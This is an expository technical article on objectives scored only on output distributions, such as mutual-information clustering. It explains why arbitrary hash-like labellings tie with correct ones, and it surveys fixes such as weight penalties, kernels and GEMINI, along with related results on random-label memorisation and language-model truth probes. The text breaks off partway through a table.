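# Input-independent solutions to objectives scored only on output distributions

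## What a score on outputs alone measures

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of labels. People usually train or grade one by comparing its answers with an answer key. Some training objectives and quality scores instead depend only on the model's outputs, for example on whether each prediction is confident and whether the predictions as a whole spread evenly over the labels. An *output-only score* is one that can be computed from the collection of outputs without knowing which input produced which output. Researchers use such scores to cluster data, to adapt trained classifiers to new data, to train language models without known answers, and to judge finished models. However, a labelling that has nothing to do with what the inputs mean can reach the highest possible score. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a labelling is meaningful,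 unless something else ties the labels to the content of the inputs.

People accept this because correct answers are often expensive or unavailable. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation that wants a model to translate plain questions into queries to its internal database. No questions with known correct queries exist for that database, and writing them would take domain experts weeks. In other cases, the data change faster than anyone can label them, or privacy rules keep annotators from seeing them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds that once a language model matches or passes human experts in a specialised field, reliable correct answers become hard to obtain. Many of the training methods it surveys base the reward on the model's own confidence, or on agreement among several of its answers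 to the same question. These methods rely on the assumption that confidence or agreement correlates with correctness.

Clustering means sorting data into groups without labels, so by definition there are no given answers to check the groups against. Ohl, Mattei and Precioso (2025) note in *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* that researchers don't even agree on what a cluster is.

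### Confidence, balance and mutual information

For each input, a classifier with K labels typically puts out K probabilities that sum to 1. Given a photograph and the labels "cat" and "dog", the output might be (0.9, 0.1). *Entropy* measures how spread out such a list of probabilities is:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

A label with probability zero contributes nothing to the sum. With base-2 logarithms, the unit of entropy is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K labels are equally probable. For two labels the maximum is 1 bit, and the output (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

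An output-only score can use entropy in two ways, which differ in the order of the steps. One can take the entropy of each output and then average over the dataset. A low average means that the model commits itself on most inputs, and the *confidence term* of a score rewards exactly this. Or one can average the outputs first, label by label, and then take the entropy of that single average. A high value means that the model uses all the labels about equally often over the dataset, and the *balance term* rewards that. Subtracting one from the other gives the balance-plus-confidence score:

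S = H(average output) − average H(output)

S lies between 0 and log₂ K. It cannot be negative because the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies.

The score dates from 1991, when Bridle, Heading and MacKay called the two properties "firmness" and "fairness" in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*. They observed that either is trivial to achieve alone, since a model that answers "cat" with certainty to every input is perfectly firm, and one that answers fifty-fifty to every input is perfectly fair. They also warned that for poorly regularised models, which have few restrictions on what they can learn, "it may also be trivial to achieve both."

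Bridle and his co-authors did not pick the two terms by hand. They started from *mutual information*, a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. The appeal for clustering is easy to see. *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* (2023) describes it as a general measure of the "correlation" between data and class labels, and a labelling that had no such correlation would surely be worthless. For an input x and a label c, the definition is

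I(x; c) = average of log₂ [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ]

where the average runs over inputs and the labels they receive. The joint probability p(x, c) equals p(x) times p(c | x), the probability of the label given the input. So p(x) cancels inside the logarithm, which leaves p(c | x) / p(c). This is convenient, since nobody can write down the probability of a photograph. The classifier's output then takes the place of p(c | x), the average output takes the place of p(c), and an average over the dataset takes the place of an average over all possible inputs. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of two logarithms gives S.

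S only estimates the mutual information, because the label proportions come from a finite dataset rather than all possible inputs. With a large dataset the gap may be negligible. A more serious limitation is that c is the model's own label, and the photograph's true class is not used anywhere in the derivation. The pixels also drop out once p(x) cancels, so the inputs remain only as a list of items to average over.

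### Six photographs

Suppose a dataset has six photographs. Files 1 to 3 show cats and files 4 to 6 show dogs. With two labels, the highest possible value of S is 1 bit.

| How the model labels the photographs | H(average output) | Average H(output) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) for every photograph | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Cat", with certainty, for every photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct label, 90% sure each time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
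| Correct label, with certainty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Label by odd or even file number, with certainty | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The models in the top two rows are *constant solutions*, which give every input the same output. The average output of such a model is the same as each single output, so the two entropies are equal and S is 0. In the third row, three outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and three of (0.1, 0.9) average to (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each output has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so S is 0.53. If each output were certain instead of 90% confident, its entropy would be 0 and S would be 1.

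In the last row, files 1, 3 and 5 get one label and files 2, 4 and 6 get the other. Each group mixes cats with dogs. The rule uses only the file numbers, so it would label any six photographs the same way. But S is 1 here as well, because every output is certain and each label covers three files.

A meaningless labelling held with complete confidence therefore scores 1, while a correct classifier with 90% confidence scores 0.53. More training on the correct labels narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since the correct classifier scores 0.92 at 99% confidence. Even at 95% confidence, an odd/even labelling scores 0.71, still well above the correct classifier at 90%.

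The example favours S because it has as many cats as dogs. If five of the six files showed cats, a correct and certain labelling would score only 0.65, because the balance term would penalise its uneven average output of (5/6, 1/6). The odd/even labelling would still score 1.

The same tie can arise with more natural-looking mistakes than sorting photographs by file number. In *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering*, Ohl, Mattei and colleagues (2022) consider data from two bell-shaped clouds of equal width. A badly placed boundary can have the same mutual information as a sensible one between the clouds, if it is sharp and leaves half the data on each side.

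### Two ways to ignore an input

The odd/even rule resembles a crude *hash function*, a fixed rule that turns data of any length into a value of fixed length. (NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in terms of strings of bits.) Programmers use hash functions to decide which slot of a table should hold a given record. The function must always return the same value for the same record, and it should fill the slots about equally. To label photographs the same way, a program can hash each file, divide the result by the number of labels, and use the remainder as the label. Every photograph gets one definite label, and over a large dataset each label is assigned to a nearly equal share of the photographs.

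S rewards definite labels used in equal shares. Here, a *hash labelling* is any fixed, confident and evenly spread assignment of inputs to labels that ignores what the inputs mean, whether or not it comes from an actual hash function.

The term "input-independent" refers to both constant solutions and hash labellings, although the two are rather different. A constant solution gives the same output for every photograph. The label is therefore statistically independent of the input, the mutual information is 0, and a score of 0 is correct.

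A hash labelling uses the input, but only as an identifier. A typical hash function reads every bit of the file, and changing one pixel can change the label. Two nearly identical pictures of the same cat are about as likely to get different labels as a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. In the statistical sense, the label depends completely on the input, since anyone who has the file can work out the label. The mutual information is at its maximum, and S is calculated correctly. The mistake is to conclude from this that the label depends on what the input shows.

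The balance term excludes constant solutions, as intended. *Deep clustering* (2018) explains that the confidence term alone leads to degenerate solutions, and that the entropy of the average output prevents them by favouring balanced partitions. But a hash labelling is balanced, so the balance term does not exclude it. Bridle and colleagues recognised this at the outset, writing that "any implausible classification of the input" could maximise their criterion if it was completely hard and divided the training set into parts of similar size. This holds for any number of labels.

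A demonstration in the tutorial by Ohl and colleagues isolates the identifier problem. Their model is a table that stores one adjustable probability per cluster for each data point. It identifies points only by row number and ignores their positions. They optimised the table for mutual information on points from three round clouds, and the resulting clusters matched none of the clouds. Unlike a hash function, the table cannot label new points, but it can settle on any balanced partition of the existing ones. When they added a term that accounts for the distances between points, the same table recovered the clouds. The table could therefore represent the correct clusters, but mutual information alone did not favour them.

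### Checking a labelling against the true classes

Researchers who test these methods usually have the true classes and withhold them until training is over. Plain accuracy is an awkward way to use them. A model trained without labels cannot know which group should be named "cat", so the grader has to try each possible naming and keep the best. Under the better naming, the odd/even labelling gets four of the six photographs right (files 1 and 3 as cats, files 4 and 6 as dogs), but any division of these photographs into two groups of three would get at least four right.

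The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) deals with both problems. It avoids names by asking, for every pair of items, whether the two belong together, and it corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, set out the calculation, which one can arrange as follows:

ARI = (T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

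N is the number of pairs of items in the dataset. P is the number of pairs in the same true class, Q is the number that the model puts in the same group, and T is the number that meet both conditions. The value of T expected by chance, given the sizes of the classes and groups, is PQ/N.

Six photographs make 15 pairs. The true classes group 6 of these pairs together, three of cats and three of dogs. The odd/even labelling also groups 6 pairs together, but only two of them are pairs of the same kind of animal (files 1 and 3, and files 4 and 6). The number expected by chance is 6 × 6 / 15 = 2.4, so the ARI is (2 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4), or about −0.11. This is slightly less agreement than chance, which is unremarkable with so few items. Of the ten ways to split the photographs into two groups of three, the correct one gets 1 and the other nine all get this same negative value, so the average is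 exactly 0.

An ARI of 1 means the labelling matches the true classes perfectly, up to the renaming of labels, and a value near 0 means it is unrelated to them. Values in between are harder to interpret. Warrens and van der Hoef show that when the groups differ in size, the index mostly reflects agreement on the large ones, so a model can do badly on a small class without lowering its score much.

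A constant solution has an ARI of 0 on the six photographs. The correct classifier that was only 90% sure has an ARI of 1 if we take its more probable label for each photograph. The odd/even labelling has an ARI of −0.11, but S ranks it above the correct classifier.

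## Why an arbitrary labelling reaches the highest score

On the six photographs, the odd/even labelling tied with the correct one because both contain three outputs of (1, 0) and three of (0, 1). They differ only in which photograph gets which output. *Re-pairing* means reassigning the same outputs among the inputs. An output-only score depends only on the collection of outputs, so re-pairing cannot change it.

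Suppose a model f gives the outputs f(x₁), …, f(x_N), and a second model g gives each input x_i the output f(x_π(i)), where π is any permutation of the numbers 1 to N. The outputs of g are the outputs of f reordered, so both models have the same output distribution and therefore the same score. If f is the perfect classifier and π is a random shuffle, g is a scrambled labelling with the perfect classifier's score.

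The proof uses no property of entropy, so a more refined score has the same problem. Suppose that five of the six photographs show cats and that the designer of the score knows this. The designer could replace the balance term with one that rewards the proportions 5/6 and 1/6, and the correct labelling would no longer lose points for its uneven classes. However, there are six ways to label one photograph as the dog, and all six get the same score even though five are wrong. The designer also couldn't separate the true labelling from its scrambled versions by comparing the full distribution of confidence values with that of a known good classifier, or by training another network to tell good collections of outputs from bad ones.

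### How many labellings reach the maximum

The balance-plus-confidence score S reaches its maximum, log₂ K, only when the balance term is as large as possible and the average output entropy is 0. Both conditions hold exactly when every output is certain and each label covers N/K of the inputs, regardless of which inputs share a label.

If N is not a multiple of K, a labelling that is certain about every input cannot use each label equally often, and the maximum is slightly below log₂ K. *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (Geiger and Amjad, 2016) shows that at least one such labelling still reaches the maximum. For a fixed set of inputs, mutual information is a convex function of the outputs, so a blend of two labellings never scores above the weighted average of their scores. Any set of uncertain outputs is a blend of fully certain labellings, so it cannot score higher than the best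 of them. The best labellings have groups as equal in size as possible. Blending can lower the score a lot. The correct labelling of the six photographs scores 1, as does the same labelling with "cat" and "dog" swapped, but a half-and-half blend of the two gives (0.5, 0.5) for every photograph and scores 0.

To count the maximisers when K divides N, line up the inputs in any order, give the first N/K of them label 1, the next N/K label 2, and so on. There are N! orders. The order within each block makes no difference, so every labelling turns up ((N/K)!)^K times. The number of labellings with the highest score is therefore

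N! / ((N/K)!)^K

Six photographs can be divided equally between two labels in 720/36 = 20 ways, and 1,000 inputs can be divided equally among 10 labels in about 8 × 10^987 ways. If the true classes have 100 members each, 10! = 3,628,800 of these labellings group the inputs correctly, differing only in which label each class gets, but if the true classes differ in size, none of them does.

Most of the other maximisers agree with the correct labelling only about as much as chance would predict. A labelling drawn at random from the full set of maximisers has an average adjusted Rand index of exactly 0, and with 1,000 inputs and 10 labels its index will rarely be more than 0.005 from 0. Ohl and colleagues cite an early empirical demonstration by Corduneanu and Jaakkola (2002) that mutual information does not depend on which samples go to which cluster, as long as the clusters are balanced.

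### Renaming and re-pairing

The 3,628,800 matching labellings differ only in the names they give the classes. If "cat" and "dog" are swapped throughout, photographs that shared a label still share one. The swap is harmless, and a few labelled examples are enough to determine which name belongs to which class (one per class, if the grouping is perfect).

Re-pairing moves labels between individual photographs and breaks up the groups. Labelled examples do little to fix this, because in a hash labelling the label of one photograph carries no information about the class of another. Someone who learned the true classes of 10 photographs out of 1,000 could correct those 10 but would learn nothing about the other 990.

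The same distinction comes up in research on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a parallel result about contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a signal of truth in a language model's internal activations. The method writes out each yes/no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations that the two versions produce. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities for the two versions, the loss for one question is

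[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first square is 0 when the two probabilities sum to 1, and the second is 0 when one of them is 0. Both conditions hold for every question if we divide the questions into two groups in any way, then set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for one group and the reverse for the other. The loss is then 0, its lowest possible value. Because the loss has no balance term, all 2^N ways of dividing N questions reach this optimum, including uneven ones.

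A second theorem uses a symmetrical version of the loss to extend the result to probes that are less than certain. For any question, replacing each of its two probabilities p with 1 − p reverses the probe's answer without changing this loss. Making this change for any selection of questions can therefore turn any probe into one that encodes an arbitrary division of them.

Burns and colleagues, who devised the method, had allowed for the names of the two groups being swapped, and assumed that somebody could tell afterwards which group was true. That assumption settles a single choice between two names, but the theorems concern a separate choice for every question.

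### Where the input goes in mutual information

S estimates the mutual information between input and label, and one might expect re-pairing to change a quantity that involves both. One can write it as

I(x; c) = H(c) − H(c | x)

where H(c | x) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who has the input. For a hash labelling, or any other fixed rule, H(c | x) is 0 and the mutual information is simply H(c), the entropy of the label frequencies. For ten labels in equal use, H(c) is 3.32 bits, whichever inputs they go to.

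Mutual information measures only how far a label narrows down which input it came from. If 1,000 inputs are split evenly among ten classes, learning the correct label cuts the candidates from 1,000 to 100. A balanced ten-way hash labelling gives the same reduction, so it scores just as high, even though the inputs that share a hash label have nothing else in common.

S can also overestimate the mutual information itself. Suppose a model tosses a coin for each photograph and outputs (1, 0) for heads and (0, 1) for tails. Every output is certain, and over a large dataset each label gets about half of the photographs. On 1,000 photographs, S averages about 0.9993 bits. But the coin toss doesn't depend on the photograph, so the true mutual information is 0.

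The derivation of S goes wrong when it substitutes the model's output for p(c | x). For the coin-toss model, the probability of "cat" given any photograph is 0.5, while the output (1, 0) is the result of one toss. Running the model twice on the same photographs would reveal the error, because about half of the labels would change. If the model instead tosses the coin once for each photograph and stores the result, it becomes a hash labelling, whose labels stay the same between runs and whose mutual information really is about 1 bit.

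### Why new data do not expose a hash

Researchers usually check whether a model has memorised its training data by testing it on new data. This works in ordinary supervised training because they have the correct answers for the new data. Without those answers, they can only compute the same output-only score again, and a hash function can score as well on new files as on old ones.

An arbitrary labelling will not divide a new sample perfectly evenly. With 1,000 new inputs and 10 labels, the counts will vary around 100, which lowers S by about 0.0065 bits on average, from a maximum of 3.32 bits. A perfect classifier would lose just as much on a random sample from ten equally common classes, because its counts would vary in the same way.

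S drops on new data if the model is less confident there than on its training inputs. A score that stays high shows only that the model's outputs are still confident and balanced on the new data.

### What the model must be able to represent

So far we have assumed that every model can produce every labelling. But the scrambled labelling is a possible solution only if it belongs to the *model class*, the set of functions that the model can represent and learn through training.

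Suppose a model sorts the six photographs by a single number, such as average brightness, and can vary only where the cut falls and which side gets which name. If no two photographs are equally bright, only one cut leaves three on each side. The model can then produce just two of the 20 labellings with the highest score. These differ only in the names, so maximising S gives a unique grouping. The labels now depend on the content of the photographs, but this is because the model is restricted to brightness, and the grouping separates cats from dogs only if brightness does.

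Large neural networks have no such restriction. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can give any chosen values to n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction uses d weights to turn each input into a single number, chosen so that no two inputs coincide, and sorts the inputs by that number. Each of the network's n units outputs 0 for numbers below its threshold and a steadily growing value above it. The thresholds are placed so that the lowest input activates only the first unit, the next input activates the first two, and so on. One can then set the units' output weights in order. The first weight gives the lowest input its chosen value, and each later weight corrects the value of the next input. These corrections leave the earlier values intact because each unit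 is off for all lower inputs.

The chosen values can be the label numbers of a hash labelling. Zhang and colleagues ran many of their experiments on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. After cropping, each image has 2,352 numbers, so about 102,000 weights would be enough to produce the chosen label for every training image. Their networks for these images had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights.

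### Networks trained on random labels

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training would reach them. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) distinguishes a network's representational capacity from its *effective capacity*. Representational capacity covers everything that some setting of the weights can express, while effective capacity covers only what a given training procedure can reach on some dataset.

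Zhang and colleagues tested effective capacity directly by replacing the label of every CIFAR10 training image with one of the ten labels at random, then training standard networks with their settings unchanged. Each image kept its random label throughout training, so the networks were in effect learning a hash labelling of the training set. The table gives accuracies in per cent, without data augmentation or penalties on large weights. Guessing would get 10% right.

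| Network | Training images, random labels | Test images, after random labels | Test images, after true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (image network) | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| AlexNet (image network) | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

The networks fitted the meaningless labels almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. It still fitted 91.18% with two common safeguards against memorisation, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (penalising large weights). On CIFAR10, however, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels. A restriction can therefore prevent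 a network from fitting random labels, but one cannot assume that a standard safeguard will do so.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits these experiments and explains why they were surprising. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, the networks should have failed to fit the random labels during training, but they failed only on the test images.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) ran a similar experiment with a language model, training Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to state its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. For each of 2,000 questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and converted the number of correct ones into a confidence target between 5% and 95%. A control run used the same targets but randomly re-paired them with the questions. Both runs ended with a loss of about 0.11, and Cacioli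 concludes that the model memorised both sets of targets equally well. This evidence is indirect because the loss also covers the words of the answers, which the re-pairing did not change.

Cacioli tested both models on 1,000 new questions and measured how often a correct answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where chance gives 0.5. The model with the real targets scored 0.774, and the one with shuffled targets scored 0.501. This comparison needed an answer key. It also rests on one model and one random seed, and Cacioli ran this version only after the preregistered version had failed.

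### Would training find a hash labelling by itself?

In all of these experiments, the experimenters supplied scrambled labels and trained the network to match them. Training on S supplies no labels. A vast number of labellings get the highest score, and which one the network ends up with depends on its design, its starting weights and the path that training takes. The random-label results show that a network can learn a hash labelling, but they are not evidence that it would do so without being given the labels.

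There is decent evidence that training usually would not arrive at an arbitrary labelling. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after randomising the labels of between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on held-out images with correct labels peaked before the networks had fitted their training set, then fell as they memorised the random labels. The networks had learned patterns shared by many images before they learned individual exceptions. The researchers also trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for a single pass over the data. With real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, how often the network got each example right varied no more than chance would predict, as one would expect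 if it had to learn each example separately.

They also found that dropout considerably slowed the memorisation of random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real ones. This fits with the ImageNet result, since a network that memorises more slowly may still memorise the labels if it trains for long enough.

Later work supports the preference for simple patterns. *Position* (2026) reviews this work, including a finding by Refinetti and colleagues (2023) that networks learn how class averages differ before they learn more complicated statistics. Chang and Bergen (2025) found that language models develop a subnetwork for pairs of adjacent words early in training. *Position* also cautions that the preference may be for frequent patterns, which may happen to be simple in natural data. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that even when networks memorise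 random labels, their weights line up with the main directions in which the images vary, which can help when the networks later train on real labels.

A hash labelling is very far from a simple, shared pattern, so training on S will probably settle on a simpler labelling first. This extrapolates from the experiments of Arpit and colleagues, in which the simple patterns helped to predict labels that the researchers had supplied. Under S, any simple pattern that divides the data evenly and sharply scores as well as any other. In photographs, that pattern might be the animal, but it might also be the brightness or the background. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a related problem in training language models, where the loss drops as soon as the model has captured one easy feature, even if it has not learned the deeper ones.

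Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems prove only that arbitrary probes with the best loss exist. The theorems do not show whether a probe can represent such a solution or whether training finds it, and the team took up these questions in experiments. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a randomly chosen half of a set of prompts containing positive and negative film reviews, and "Shed" to the other half. They then ran contrast-consistent search and two standard clustering methods on the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. All three methods recovered the sentiment of the reviews well without the added words, but adding them reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50%, which is chance. The two clustering methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results over 50 runs that differed only in the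 probe's random starting values, and it predicted the added word perfectly in a substantial number of them.

Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a marker, so another experiment used a more natural one, a sentence reporting whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's sentiment.

The researchers assigned the added word and Alice's opinion at random, so a grouping by either one is as unrelated to the reviews as a hash labelling would be. Unlike a hash labelling, though, these groupings depend on something visible in the prompt.

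## Clustering by mutual information, from 1991 to the present

Clustering is the oldest use of the balance-plus-confidence score S. Researchers noticed early that S alone could not identify meaningful groups, and most kept it and added something that depends on the inputs. A *linking term* is any added loss, constraint or restriction whose value changes when the same outputs are re-paired with different inputs. The earliest linking terms in clustering penalized complicated models, and later ones measured distances between inputs.

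### Ten groups in a single cloud

Bridle and colleagues wanted a general way to turn a classifier that learns from labelled examples into one that learns without labels. Bridle had found a method in 1988, but it suited only a narrow family of models. S depends only on label probabilities, so it can train any classifier that produces them. This generality also means that S contains no description of what a good group looks like.

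Their demonstration used 30 points from a single round cloud in the plane, so there were no separate clusters to find. The classifier had ten reference points w₁ to w₁₀, one for each label, and gave an input x these probabilities:

p(label i | x) is proportional to exp(−|x − wᵢ|²)

An input is therefore most likely to get the label of the nearest reference point. The reference points began inside the cloud, and training moved them outwards until they formed a circle around it. By then the classifier had divided the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of data points.

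It may seem odd that the reference points left the data, but the confidence term explains it. For any two labels, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

2x · (wᵢ − wⱼ) + a constant

The farther apart the two reference points are, the faster the outputs change as x crosses the boundary between them. Moving the reference points outwards therefore makes the outputs more confident, even though the data have not changed.

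The resulting regions had simple shapes because this classifier can draw only straight boundaries. Bridle and colleagues noted that simple models often lack the capacity to break up the input space into highly contorted regions. More complex models can do so, and the researchers therefore called for objective ways of making networks prefer simple solutions, citing MacKay's work on Bayesian methods. They also admitted that the meaning of a "natural" partition is "rather ill-defined", as it is when one round cloud is divided among ten labels.

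### A penalty on large weights

According to the 2025 tutorial by Ohl and colleagues, work on clustering models of this kind resumed about two decades later. In 2010, Gomes, Krause and Perona, in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*, proposed to maximise

F = S − λ(|w₁|² + |w₂|² + … + |w_K|²)

Their method, RIM, starts from logistic regression, which gives each label k a score w_k · x + b_k and converts the K scores into probabilities. Each w_k is a list of weights, one for each number that describes the input x, and b_k is an offset. RIM penalizes large weights but not the offsets, and the researcher chooses the strength of the penalty, λ.

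To see why this helps, take two labels. The model's confidence in its label for an input depends on the input's distance d from the boundary, and on a steepness s, which is the length of w₁ − w₂:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−sd))

A prediction is 99% confident when s × d is about 4.6. If the nearest inputs are 1 unit from the boundary, a steepness of 4.6 is enough. If some are only 0.1 units away, the steepness has to be 46, and the penalty is 100 times larger because it grows with the square of the weights. A model can still place its boundary through a dense group of inputs, but then either its weights must be very large or its predictions for many of those inputs will be uncertain. Without the penalty, the steepness could grow without limit, and every balanced split the model can draw would come arbitrarily close to the maximum of S.

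The two bell-shaped clouds in the 2022 paper by Ohl and colleagues show how bad such a split can be. The clouds are equal in size and lie on a line, and a sensible model cuts the line halfway between them. A perverse model gives one label to everything between the two centres and the other to everything outside, so it cuts through the densest part of each cloud. As both models become certain of their labels, the gap in mutual information approaches 1 − H(β) bits, where β is the share of the data between the centres and H(β) is the entropy of (β, 1 − β). If the centres are three standard deviations apart, β is 0.49865 and the gap is only about five millionths of a bit, but the perverse labelling has an adjusted Rand index of about 0 because it splits each cloud in half.

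Two-label logistic regression cannot produce the perverse labelling, because it can divide a line at only one point and that labelling requires two. A more flexible model could produce it, but under a penalty on steepness the labelling would score poorly, because many inputs lie close to the two dividing points.

### Penalising curved boundaries

Straight boundaries are too restrictive for many datasets, so Gomes and colleagues also gave RIM a version with curved ones. It relies on a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The score f(x) for a label is now a weighted sum of the similarities between x and each training input, plus an offset:

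f(x) = a₁k(x₁, x) + … + a_N k(x_N, x) + b

The penalty for this label is λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖² is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. A standard inequality shows what the penalty restricts:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ × √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

The square root is small for similar inputs, so their scores can differ much only if ‖f‖ is large. Suppose every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. Separating two inputs with a similarity of 0.98 then requires at least 50 times the penalty of separating two inputs with a similarity of 0 equally confidently. A hash labelling separates similar inputs throughout the dataset, so its penalty is about as large as a labelling's can be. The kernel determines which inputs count as similar, and someone has to choose it.

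### How RIM performed

Gomes and colleagues illustrated the role of each term on a small dataset with three clusters. With the confidence term alone, the model tended to remove boundaries, since without them no input's label is uncertain. With S but no penalty, it split the data into too many groups, because the balance term rewards using every available label. If there are as many labels as inputs, giving each input its own label maximises S. With all three terms, the model found the three clusters.

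When RIM started with 50 labels on the same data, only three still had any inputs at the end. A label that no input uses needs no weights, so it adds nothing to the weight penalty. The offset, which is not penalized, can then push the label's probability towards zero. Fewer labels typically remain in use as λ rises. The researcher no longer has to specify the number of groups, but the choice of λ strongly influences it.

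F has many local optima, so Gomes and colleagues needed a good starting point. They recommend splitting the data into many small groups with k-means or a similar method, then training the classifier to reproduce those groups before optimising F. K-means assigns each input to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats. Nearby inputs therefore tend to share a label before the optimisation of F begins. The results on real data support the penalty combined with this starting point, so we can't tell how well the penalty would have done from a random start.

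The image test used 1,400 photographs from the Caltech-256 collection, with 350 each of faces, motorbikes, aeroplanes and T-shirts. Gomes and colleagues compared the photographs using an existing kernel designed for images. RIM matched the true classes best when it produced four clusters, and no other method matched them as well at any setting. It beat spectral clustering and maximum margin clustering at every number of clusters. It beat k-means with a kernel between four and eight clusters and did about as well elsewhere. K-means did fairly well without using S, which suggests that the kernel already contained much of the information needed to find the classes.

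RIM did less well on two molecular datasets. One had 1,178 protein structures, some of them enzymes, and the other had 4,127 chemical compounds, some of them active in an anti-cancer screen. RIM again came closest to the true classes, but the plotted adjusted Rand indices stay below about 0.2 for the proteins and 0.06 for the compounds. The penalty ties labels to the kernel's measure of similarity, which may have had little to do with whether a protein is an enzyme.

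### The widest gap between balanced groups

For linear models, the penalty breaks the tie among balanced labellings even as λ shrinks towards zero. *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* proves that the best labelling in this limit is the balanced one with the widest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest input.

Intuitively, every balanced straight split scores close to the maximum when the weights are large enough. Many such splits exist, since a line at almost any angle can divide points scattered in the plane in half. The tiny penalty then favours the split that reaches a given confidence with the smallest weights. By the formula for confidence, this is the split whose nearest inputs are farthest from the boundary. Support vector machines, a classic method for learning from labelled data, choose their boundaries on the same principle.

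The widest margin is a reasonable way to separate two clusters, but the theorem compares only balanced splits. If one cluster has three times as many members as the other, a balanced boundary must cut through the larger one, however wide the gap between them.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of cluster the weight penalty favours. *Deep clustering* claimed that, for balanced partitions, maximising S with this penalty by a certain approximate method is equivalent to a soft form of k-means, which looks for compact groups. The margin paper rejects this, saying that the proof contains technical errors, and gives an example in which k-means finds compact groups while S finds the balanced split with the widest gap. It accepts that the two methods agree when the clusters are round clouds of equal width. If the margin paper is right, a researcher who adds the penalty is choosing to look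 for gaps rather than compact groups, and may get different clusters as a result.

The theorem offers less protection for deep networks. Their last layer is usually linear, but it acts on features that the earlier layers compute, and a flexible network can compute features that place any chosen inputs on either side of a wide gap. The margin paper illustrates this with a network that forms random clusters of inputs even though its boundary is straight in feature space. It concludes that the earlier layers need restricting too. In its experiments with large networks, it penalises all the weights and adds a loss that encourages the network to give the same label to altered versions of an input.

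### Building distance into the score

Ohl and colleagues took a different route in 2022. They left the model free and changed the score. Their starting point was another way of writing mutual information:

I(x; c) = average over labels c of D(p(x | c), p(x))

Here p(x | c) is the distribution of the inputs labeled c, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. In this form, mutual information measures how much the inputs in each cluster differ from inputs in general.

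This divergence depends only on the ratio p(x | c) / p(x) at each input, which by Bayes' rule equals p(c | x) / p(c). It does not compare the content of the inputs, so two clusters whose members are thoroughly intermingled count as just as different as two at opposite ends of the space.

Other divergences based on the same ratio also give scores that depend only on the outputs. Ohl and colleagues tried two of them, total variation and squared Hellinger distance, and both reduce to formulas that contain only outputs and label proportions.

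The alternatives that do respond to re-pairing use distances between inputs. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) describes each input by a set of features, averages the features within each group, and measures how far apart the averages are. A kernel determines the features. With the simplest kernel, the linear one, they are the numbers that make up the input. The *Wasserstein distance* is the least effort needed to move the points of one group onto those of another, where the effort depends on how far each point moves. Ohl and colleagues call the whole family generalised mutual information, or GEMINI.

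To see the effect in the six photographs, suppose someone measures each animal's snout length and gets 1, 2 and 3 for the cats in files 1 to 3, and 7, 8 and 9 for the dogs in files 4 to 6. The overall mean is 5. The table gives the MMD score with a linear kernel, which here is the average distance between a group's mean and the overall mean.

| How the model labels the photographs | Group means | MMD score | S |
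|---|---|---|---|
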